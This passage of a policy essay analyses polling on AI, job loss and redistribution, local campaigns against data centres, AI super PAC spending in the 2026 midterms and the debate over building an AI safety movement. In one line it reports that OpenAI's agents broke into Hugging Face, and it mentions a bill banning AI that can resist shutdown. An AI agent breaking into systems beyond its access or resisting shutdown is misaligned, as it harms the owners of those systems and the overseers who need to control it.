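That would be a pleasant bonus but would not replace a wage. The payments could grow enormously if AI did most of the world's work, as in the abundance story, but people who lose their jobs before then would need other help.

In 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar proposed a tax on the use of AI to pay for jobs programmes, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. The article also reports a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive group. It found that 84% supported free training for displaced workers, and 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers, with the money going to an unemployment fund. AI companies have discussed similar ideas. In October 2025 Anthropic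 published a list of options that included help for displaced workers, taxes on AI use and a national fund with stakes in AI companies.

Britons are less enthusiastic when a poll gives them an alternative. In April 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), asking them to choose between opposing statements.

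| Choice | In favour | Preferred the alternative | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government guarantees retraining and support (or individuals keep their own skills up to date) | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Companies that replace workers pay a retraining tax, even if AI spreads more slowly (or no extra taxes) | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| Workers get higher pay if AI makes them more productive (or employers keep the gains) | 58% | 16% | 25% |

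The gap between 84% and 53% doesn't show that Americans want retraining more than the British do, because almost anyone will accept free training when they aren't offered an alternative. The American poll also covered only working-class voters. King's College London's questions are a better guide to what would keep public support in a political argument, and the policies still win there by about two to one or more.

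### Americans and Britons on the promised future

In November 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Respondents also wanted humans to make all major decisions (68%), opposed legal rights for AI (72%) and rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI (59%).

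Teslo concludes that preventing extinction would not be enough to satisfy Americans, since most dislike the future that is supposed to follow if AI goes right. This seems correct about work and control, the subjects the poll covered. But people may also want AI to cure diseases, and the poll did not measure that.

In an earlier Blue Rose poll of 6,594 people, conducted in March 2026, 69% thought a superintelligent AI would be harmful and 17% thought it would be beneficial, yet 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic (Blue Rose Research, 2026). In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a technology think tank with industry funding, accuses the firm of emphasising the alarming result and burying the balanced one. But the two results measure different things, since someone can look forward to better versions of today's AI and still dread superintelligence. ITIF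 also objects to a test advertisement which claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. That complaint is fair, because testing an advertisement with a false figure tells us little about how an honest campaign would do.

In the November poll, 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. Two months earlier, CBS News had summarised its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The different questions are a more likely explanation for this gap than growing hostility to AI. Pressing a button takes no effort, and people could keep the AI systems they already use. Someone who wants slower progress might also press it if the only alternative were to do nothing.

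Dislike of a jobless future appears in other polls too. Ramamurti reports that in an earlier Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans, more people wanted a job guarantee than a basic income, although those who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned towards a basic income. Even among young people, fewer than 30% thought it would be good if AI did most of the work and people could pursue their interests. TIME (2026) describes a survey across 60 countries in which 52% preferred a world of guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one of guaranteed income. The survey had only a little over 1,000 respondents, or about 17 per country, so it is much weaker evidence.

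This is partly because people value work itself. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), an October survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that Americans feared AI would take much of the meaning out of work. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 voters wrote about what people should do for income and purpose if AI keeps taking over more work. Many suggested caring for others or learning a skilled trade, and some questioned whether income should depend on a job at all.

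People also doubt that they would get the money. In a survey of over 7,300 adults reported in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), people expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. In Britain, 65% expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share them fairly. Most people therefore seem to believe the abundance story's claim that the economy will grow, but not its claim that everyone will benefit.

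Employers' behaviour gives workers grounds to doubt that they will share in the gains from AI. In the King's College London survey, 58% of employers agreed that workers should get higher pay if AI makes them more productive. But among the 396 employers who had already seen productivity gains, 14% had raised pay or bonuses, while 41% had bought more AI or other technology. In a US poll by Groundwork and Ipsos, over half of workers expected AI to benefit only or mostly owners and executives, and 6% thought workers would benefit, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Workers Say AI Will Make Jobs Harder*.

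Teslo describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and live on welfare. He agreed that people should be angry with him, but did not expect to meet them. He was more candid than most, but remarks like his probably make the promise of a basic income less persuasive. In Spain, by contrast, the people losing their jobs had representatives in the negotiations.

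### Does news of automation raise support for redistribution?

Political scientists have long expected that people who fear for their jobs will want more protection from the state. Surveys partly support this. In most of the studies reviewed in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), workers at greater risk from automation are more likely to favour unemployment benefits or redistribution. They are usually no keener on retraining than other workers, and sometimes less keen.

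Most experiments have not produced the same effect. In one that Haslberger and colleagues summarise, Aina Gallego and her co-authors told people in Spain about the risks of new technology. This did not increase participants' support for compensation, but it did increase their support for slowing technological change. In a series of studies by the political scientist Zhang, information about automation changed what people believed about the risk but not which policies they wanted.

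These findings can be reconciled with the surveys. A welder who has watched robots take over half her factory has had years to connect her job with politics, and reading a paragraph about automation is a very weak substitute for that. Workers in risky jobs may also have supported redistribution all along because they earn less. And an experiment can't raise support much if most people already agree with the policy.

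Haslberger and colleagues tried to give people direct experience of ChatGPT. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 to use it for three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions on a difficult text. They told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Afterwards everyone answered questions about their jobs, AI and the duties of government.

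Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. It did not make them more afraid of losing their jobs. But they became more supportive of government training and described themselves as more left-wing. Their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose, though the evidence for those increases was borderline.

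Haslberger and colleagues think these people expected to gain from AI themselves and worried about others who would not. This explanation is plausible, but they did not register it in advance. They had planned to test whether AI made people fear for their own jobs. Men's support for training rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's did not change. The experiment also took place before most offices had adopted the technology. A participant whose employer has since replaced some of her colleagues with AI might respond quite differently to another half hour with a chatbot.

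Their explanation would also account for the opposite results on retraining. Workers at risk of losing their jobs tend to prefer money to retraining, since a 55-year-old, for example, may not want to start again. People who feel safe like the idea of others retraining. The British survey fits this pattern, because 52% of workers thought they were unlikely ever to need a new career because of AI, yet 53% wanted the government to guarantee retraining for workers who do.

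The Spanish participants wanted to slow technology down after reading about a threat, while the British participants became less keen on limits after using ChatGPT, a helpful tool. The results don't really conflict, because the two groups had different experiences. But the British result is a problem for campaigners who want to slow AI, because as more people find AI useful, they may come to favour generous help for its victims and fewer restrictions on its development.

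### Does a remedy rally people or calm them?

People who protest tend to believe that acting together can work, and a proposed remedy such as the nuclear Freeze makes this easier to believe. A demand for a public stake in AI companies, or for a tax that pays for jobs, should therefore help a campaign more than another warning about unemployment.

A remedy that people think they already have makes them less likely to mobilise instead. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans, for example, reduced worry about the ozone layer. The yellow vests' protests also shrank in the months after Macron's concessions, although police action and exhaustion contributed. The Spanish agreement mainly prevented a fight over the mines, which helped the miners and the climate, but it did not start a movement.

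I therefore expect a credible remedy to increase mobilisation while people are still demanding it, and to reduce mobilisation once somebody in power seems to have granted it. No experiment on AI has tested this directly. Blue Rose's polls record opinions, and Bergquist and colleagues asked people which package they preferred, not whether they would march for it. To test it, researchers could describe the same job losses to everyone but tell one group that the government had no plan, another that a campaign was demanding a job guarantee, and a third that Congress had just passed one. They could then give everyone the chance to sign a petition.

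At present, promises about AI seem unlikely to calm many people, because people don't believe them. In the March 2026 poll, 79% of respondents worried that the government had no plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI. When a technology executive describes a basic income in an interview, people may even get angrier, because he has confirmed that he expects them to lose their work and has offered nothing they could enforce.

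A deal that people did trust could weaken a campaign against extinction risk, as an age limit on chatbots might. People who had joined because they feared for their jobs would have good reason to stop campaigning, while AI companies continued their riskiest research.

Campaigners could reduce this risk by asking for compensation and limits in the same law, as the Spanish agreement covered both mine closures and help for miners. The British retraining tax combines the two a little, since 53% supported it "even if this slows AI adoption". But the tax would slow the use of AI in ordinary workplaces, while a company rich enough to train the most advanced models could probably pay it and keep training them.

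## When has concern about AI become political action?

The biggest political fight over AI so far has been about data centres. Campaigns about the technology itself have involved far fewer people, although a few bereaved parents have helped to change the law.

| Campaign | People involved | Demand | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI protest, London, February 2026 | About 300 | A pause on the most powerful AI | No pause |
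| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Two men | AI companies stop the race to general intelligence | No reply |
| ControlAI in Britain, to December 2025 | Over 100 members of Parliament | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | No bill |
| Parents' campaigns, 2024–25 | A few families | Protection for children who use chatbots | A state law and one company's age limit |
| Data centre opposition, May 2024 to June 2025 | At least 142 local groups | Stop or limit one project | About 14 projects blocked, 19 delayed |

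### Marchers, lobbyists and parents

The London figure comes from a single account. Morgan (2026), writing for the website UnHerd, mentions what was probably the same event, a march that a new group called Pull the Plug was planning for that month at OpenAI's London offices.

Other activists have tried to make up for small numbers with sacrifice or disruption. Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, living on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, and a second man began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. The press covered them, but the companies did not respond. Reichstadter helped found Stop AI, which has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI that matches human abilities. PauseAI, by contrast, requires its members to obey the law.

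Stop AI once carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". In late 2025, its new leader began to talk less about extinction because he thought people who get too scared shut down. The change split the group, which expelled one of its founders after he hit the new leader. Members now also talk about surveillance, weapons and jobs, which is broadly consistent with the findings of the message experiments.

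ControlAI, a campaign group that works on extinction risk from AI, briefs British politicians one at a time and asks them to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had signed a statement of support, a good result for a small organisation, though signing doesn't commit them to vote for such rules. The Labour Party promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto, but its government had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

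Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides got further. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer killed himself, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024. In September 2025 she and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate committee. The next month California passed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a plan for users who mention suicide, and lets families sue if they are harmed. Character.AI then said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

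The parents had a company to sue, a court that had to hear their case and a bill to support. A state senator had introduced the bill months before the Raine case became public, so the parents strengthened an existing effort. California's governor signed that bill and vetoed a stricter one on the same day. Neither bill addressed loss of control over AI.

### Why a data centre is easier to stop

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local campaigns against data centers in the United States. Its first report counted 142 groups in 24 states between May 2024 and March 2025. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) puts the value of the projects they blocked or delayed at $64 billion. The figure for the following three months was $98 billion.

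These sums make the opposition look stronger than it was, because they count delayed projects as well as cancelled ones. One $17 billion project near Atlanta makes up more than a sixth of the later total, and the county had only imposed a 180-day moratorium. Construction was also booming, so there were more projects to object to. The report relies on news stories, court filings and social media, so it will record more opposition when journalists take an interest.

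Wilmington, Ohio, shows how a local group can force a decision. The city had rezoned four plots of land from housing to light industry for a $6 billion data centre. To put the change to a vote, opponents needed signatures equal to 35% of the votes cast there in the last election for governor. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives the requirement as 1,122, so the number of votes in that election was about:

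1,122 ÷ 0.35 = 3,206

Residents handed in 1,529 signatures in March. In November voters rejected the rezoning of all four plots.

The campaign targeted a site that everybody in Wilmington could find on a map. The developer could not build there without a zoning change, which state law allowed residents to challenge. The campaign also had a date, which gave people a reason to sign in March and vote in November instead of putting it off. Training a more powerful model usually involves no such vote or hearing.

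Culpepper expects business to get its way on dull technical subjects, as zoning used to be. Zoning stops being one once residents fill the council chamber, though developers can still fight back. In Archbald, Pennsylvania, where companies want to build about 50 server warehouses, one developer has sued and another has tried to make six of the seven council members withdraw from decisions, according to WXPR's *Governors' races including Wisconsin are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026).

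Sometimes the prospect of a vote is enough to make a developer withdraw. In Monterey Park, California, the developer withdrew in March 2026 and left the ballot campaign to its opponents. Residents still voted for a ban. One organiser told Governing that future councils could not overturn it, even if developers paid to elect friendlier members.

### A declaration and a bill

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for people to stay in charge of AI, for limits on concentrated power, and for companies to be liable for harm. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the National Association of Evangelicals also signed, as did PauseAI, ControlAI, Megan Garcia and several parents' groups.

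This breadth is valuable because it brings in unions and churches, which have members and regular meetings. However, a statement of principles is easier to endorse than a bill.

The Future of Life Institute commissioned its own poll of 1,004 likely voters. *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred an approach in which humans stay in charge, children are safe, privacy is strong and companies answer for harm. Only 10% preferred fast progress with few heavy rules. The first option contained half a dozen popular promises and mentioned no cost, so the result is weak evidence of how people would choose if safety meant slower medical research or higher prices. On a more specific question about superintelligence, 69% supported a ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, and 9% opposed one.

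In early September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human thinking and can resist attempts to shut them down. The bill would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written rules. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against, with support from 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans.

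The article paraphrases the question, and by its account respondents gave a single answer on both the temporary pause and the permanent ban, so someone who liked only the pause could have answered either way. Politico's poll that month, which offered continued development as an alternative and gave a reason for it, found Trump's voters almost evenly divided. Republican support for the bill would therefore probably fall once opponents began to argue that it would help China. But Data for Progress published its results one day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so most respondents had probably answered before his warning, and it is unlikely to explain their support.

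### What the super PACs got for their money

Meanwhile, companies were trying to influence who would write the laws. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections. The network wants a national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the rival network, Public First, which two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, set up to support candidates who favour regulation.

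OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave such groups a total of over $180 million before the midterms.

Viewers would have learned little of this from the advertisements, many of which did not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network paid for one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The donors evidently wanted allies in both parties and did not expect to win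 votes by praising AI.

The two networks clashed most openly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that Bores was not close to the lead when Leading the Future chose him as its first opponent. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, groups that favour AI safety eventually spent $19 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The total for the two main networks alone was $21.3 million.

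Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Public First's side had backed Bores and spent more than twice as much as its rival. But the result was hardly a victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told both companies that he would not take instructions from them.

It is hard to say what the money changed. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, a lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that Bores had been polling in single digits and that the attacks had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The lawyer had reason to favour that explanation, and $19 million in advertising supporting Bores must have helped too. Lasher was the favourite, with $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former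 mayor.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, thinks such spending is partly meant to warn other politicians that they will become targets if they lead a push for regulation without the industry. Gun owners seem to have influenced senators through a similar fear. The results so far make the threat less convincing. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the industry's money and won his state senate primary.

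Both networks spent heavily in the primaries and then largely withdrew. Sledge analysed the campaign finance records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of his findings, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash in late October.

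The main exception was South Carolina, where a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million in the final weeks to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

### Forty of forty-one

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local contests about data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. It won 27 by passing measures and 13 by defeating them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

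| What voters did | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Banned data centres completely | 5 |
| Banned most or only the large ones | 12 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Set zoning rules, required a public vote or demanded financial guarantees | 5 |
| Expressed opposition without legal force | 2 |
| Refused rezoning, land use or negotiating terms that would have helped a project | 6 |
| Refused to express support | 7 |

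The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. Voters had also opposed data centres in six local votes earlier that year.

This run of results is remarkable, though the raw count slightly overstates it. Nine of the 40 votes had no legal force, and four concerned the plots in Wilmington. Ohio held 21 of the votes. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* says that all 21 passed restrictions, but Bonatesta's list shows that 15 did and the other six defeated proposals that favoured data centres.

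The towns that voted on data centres were not a random sample of American towns. A measure usually reaches the ballot because someone nearby is angry enough to collect signatures, and a town that welcomes its data centre has no reason to hold a vote. Even so, the results match the surveys. The AP Voter Poll, a large election survey, found that about three-quarters of voters opposed a new data centre in their community. CBS News's *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found majority opposition in cities, suburbs and rural areas in each state it examined.

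The local contests over data centres are the best evidence that opposition crosses party lines. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Many people evidently voted against a data centre, which they could do without voting against their party.

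### Governors who changed their minds

Three Democrats who campaigned for limits on new data centres won governorships held by Republicans. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium on new data centres and an end to their tax breaks, and beat Governor Greg Abbott by 57% to 41%. In Ohio, Amy Acton promised to allow new ones only if they paid all their utility costs, used union labour and stayed off farmland. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms proposed a statewide pause.

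Their opponents and colleagues had also begun to call for tighter controls on AI projects. Abbott once wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in September he told regulators to stop issuing permits until they had audited the electricity grid. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had appeared beside Amazon executives to announce a $20 billion investment. By August he was attacking "predatory developers" and demanding that projects win local approval first, and he kept his job.

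In Wisconsin the pressure came from the right. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate, ran an advertisement about "Data Center David Crowley". Crowley, a Democrat, had opposed a moratorium but later supported one, and he won.

KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* cites a count by Data Center Watch in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor wanted tighter rules on data centres and 12 wanted a ban or moratorium. The count doesn't show that the issue decided those races, because many losing candidates also wanted tighter rules, and the issue can't affect a voter's choice between two candidates who agree on it. It is better evidence that politicians were afraid of the issue, which is also a form of influence.

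### Did 56% of voters care about AI, or 1%?

An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. But AI came last, at 1%, when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters after the election what had driven their vote.

The two results are compatible because the questions work differently. NBC's question was prompted, meaning that it named the issue and asked how much it mattered. A voter could call AI a major factor and say the same about prices, corruption and health care. Cygnal's question made the issues compete for one place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 voters answered both kinds of question:

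| Issue | Crucial or major factor | The one thing that drove the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of living | 90 | 55 |
| Corruption | 70 | 25 |
| Health care | 65 | 12 |
| AI and data centres | 56 | 1 |
| Immigration | 50 | 7 |
| Total | 331 | 100 |

The average voter in this example named more than three issues as crucial or major but could give only one as the reason for her vote. Nearly all of the 56 people who cared about AI cared more about another issue.

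The prompted figure probably overstates how many people had data centres in mind when they voted, since some had not thought about them until the interviewer brought them up. Cygnal's figure is probably too low, because someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill might well answer "cost of living". The labels also differ, and "AI" on its own may make people think of chatbots rather than data centres.

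In the AP Voter Poll, which did not offer "major" as an answer, about a quarter of voters called AI data centres "crucial" to their vote. Blue Rose Research compared 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other but still ranked 29th.

None of these questions measures how many people voted differently because of AI. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

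### A good year for Democrats anyway

The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and conditions in 2026 were unusually bad for it. Petrol averaged $4.11 a gallon on polling day, a record high for an election day, largely because of the conflict with Iran. About four in ten voters called the economy the country's top issue, and roughly eight in ten said inflation had caused their household at least moderate hardship, according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats, in places with and without data centres.

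Some commentators drew stronger conclusions about AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "boosters". That sounds damning, but it needs a comparison with the Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if voters had ignored AI completely:

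15 × 0.80 = 12

Most of the defeated members also represented competitive districts, where any Republican was in danger.

Political spending is no better as a test. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Elon Musk gave more than $445 million and the cryptocurrency industry spent $166 million, and that they too gained little from it. Donors who backed Republicans did badly regardless of the cause they were promoting.

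The national swing can probably explain most of the Democrats' gains, including much of Hinojosa's 16-point margin. It is a much weaker explanation for the local measures, which had no party label and passed in Republican areas. Data centres may also have made the argument about prices more effective by giving voters something to blame for part of their bills. Peter Hubbard, a Democrat who won a seat on Georgia's utility commission in November 2025, said that affordability was the main issue he heard about, with data centres a close second. Campaigners evidently thought the subject was effective, since they spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres.

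Researchers could test this with the Spanish coal study's method, by comparing the swing in counties facing a proposed data centre with the swing in similar counties without one. An extra swing of 1 or 2 points would have decided some close races but not the one in Texas.

### From server halls to safety law

Since the election, most of the specific proposals have been about construction. Crowley is considering rules that would make developers disclose their water and energy use, win local support and protect other customers from the cost. Governors can pause building, end tax breaks and, in some states, choose who regulates the utilities, but none of these powers lets them test an AI model. OpenAI responded within days of the vote by making commitments to the towns where it builds and asking for "clear rules for how the industry builds".

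Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Representative Casar said the new Democratic majority in the House must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", and that Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. Sanders used the local results to call for a national ban on new data centres. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, so hearings are more likely than laws for the next two years. Hearings could still help people worried about losing control of AI, because Congress can subpoena the evidence that companies now remove from published evaluations.

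Voters who oppose data centres overlap with people who want AI safety law. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. In Cygnal's focus groups, participants described the buildings as "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance, which suggests that their objections went beyond noise and water. Some politicians, including Lasher and William Lawrence, already speak for both groups. Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly on fears about data centres and then called for a pause on AI models as well.

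But opponents of data centres and supporters of AI safety laws want different things when a particular decision comes up. Someone who lives beside a proposed site succeeds if the company builds in another county, or in Malaysia, where Google announced a $15 billion expansion after the vote, but the model it trains there would be just as dangerous. A company could also meet all of Acton's conditions, paying its bills and hiring union electricians on an old factory site, and then train a system that no outsider had tested. Supporters of safety laws may not mind data centres. Anthropic, for example, helps fund candidates who want regulation and needs enormous amounts of computing power itself.

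Moratoriums on new data centres might slow the most advanced AI as a side effect. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States. Many people who fear extinction from AI would welcome a slowdown, but the bans would delay computing for hospitals as well as new models, and companies would probably prioritise their most valuable research when allocating the capacity they had.

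A data centre permit could in principle serve both safety campaigners and residents. A state could require the developer of any very large site to pay for its electricity and submit the models it trains there to independent testing. Campaigners would then have a public hearing to prepare for and attend. But residents would have to care enough about the testing to insist on it when the company offered them cheaper power instead.

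## Does it help or hurt when experts campaign?

The first in a series of government summits on AI, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, refused to treat safety as the main subject. Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, thought the experts' old method had stopped working. As Leicht tells it, politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Two years later many believed they understood it well enough, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken in earlier fights over regulation. Safety rules did well in polls, but hardly any voters made them a priority.

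Many campaigners agreed with all of this and decided to build a mass movement. Leicht thought that would make things worse.

### The case against a movement

In September 2025 Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued that experts would lose control of the movement's demands. A mass movement needs a simple aim that lasts for years, like "leave the European Union" in Britain, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. If people had joined in 2023 to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, their demand would already be out of date, and changing it would feel to many of them like betrayal. They would also struggle to tell whether they were winning, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can use the number of deaths to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expected other causes, such as the environment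 or hostility to big companies, to take over the movement.

He also feared that the support would look manufactured. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI. Leicht thinks senators listened because the opposition seemed genuine. A politician doesn't much care about the votes of 5,000 activists, but she may take their activism as a sign of what many more people think. If she learns that wealthy donors recruited them, she will probably ignore them, and perhaps also other voters who call unprompted.

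The third danger was to the experts' reputation. Most people know nothing about AI safety, so the most visible protester may shape their whole idea of the field, and opponents will quote her to discredit researchers who have never met her.

Finally, the cause might become tied to one party. In his essay on the Paris summit, Leicht wrote that Republicans already associated AI safety with Democrats closely enough to punish it, while Democrats didn't care enough to fight for it. He preferred small groups with a narrow purpose, such as Encode, which speaks for young people and has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children.

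### The case for one

Social Change Lab, which ran the British message trial, and several campaign groups reply that a new government can undo what insiders win. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives two examples, and few voters would have noticed either. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to share information with the government, and President Trump revoked it. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and by late 2025 was preparing to weaken and delay it.

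Campaigners also argued that companies could always outspend a handful of experts, so experts needed many supporters. They thought Congress would eventually pass a law on AI whatever the specialists did. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that the organised groups that take part will shape that law, and that it will omit the concerns of safety specialists who avoid politics.

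A movement doesn't make gains permanent either. Abortion-rights campaigners had both professionals and local activists and still lost the national right in 2022. But a large membership can at least punish politicians who vote for a reversal.

In June 2025 the lab's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, in Waging Nonviolence, listed five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money, and a political opening. By the autumn of 2026 at least four were arguably present. People were angry about jobs and data centres, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, safety groups had money, and an election was coming. But campaigns about the technology itself remained small. A March protest at Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) reported just over 1,000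 pledges to join a march on Washington. The missing element may be a leader, or it may be the clubs, churches and union branches that earlier campaigns relied on, which aren't on the lab's list.

### Whose demands, and whose money?

Leicht was partly right about the demands. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on building data centres until Congress passed further laws. Their stated aim was the safety of humanity, but Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that the proposal was not what safety specialists had hoped for. Yet by September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were proposing to ban uncontrollable superhuman AI itself. According to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Casar had become worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leicht had cited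 that book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as an example of the crude messages a movement would produce.

Professional groups can also become unable to compromise. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have turned the strictest state safety laws into federal law in exchange for overriding many other state laws on AI. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how leading safety groups rejected it outright. One ran advertisements against Trahan that did not discuss what the bill would do for safety. These groups had allied with unions and child safety campaigners, who would never have given up state laws for rules on the most advanced models. The coalition had therefore lost much of the flexibility Leicht wanted to protect, even though it was run by paid staff and had no mass membership. He admits the bill would probably have failed anyway.

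The claim that industry can outspend everyone else did badly in 2026. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, compares what the AI super PACs spent on the midterms up to 6 November:

$44.4 million ÷ $27.9 million = 1.6

Groups that wanted regulation spent 1.6 times as much as the industry's network. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the network's main super PAC had received no new donations in the previous quarter. These figures leave out lobbying, on which companies may still spend far more. Some of the money for regulation came from Anthropic, so the contest was partly between one AI company and the backers of another.

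That money makes the charge of manufactured support easier to believe, and Leicht expects much more such funding as employees of AI companies sell their shares. But opponents make the charge whether or not it is true. Reagan blamed the nuclear Freeze on foreign agents without producing evidence. The best defence is probably support that donors could hardly have bought, such as the 40 local votes against data centres.

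### What happens to a scientist who takes a position

Leicht's warning about credibility is the easiest to test. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson. Each person saw one of six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported a finding about carbon dioxide. In three others, he described the dangers, discussed the pros and cons of different policies, or urged people to act without saying how. In the last two, he argued for a specific policy, either limits on emissions from power stations or more nuclear plants.

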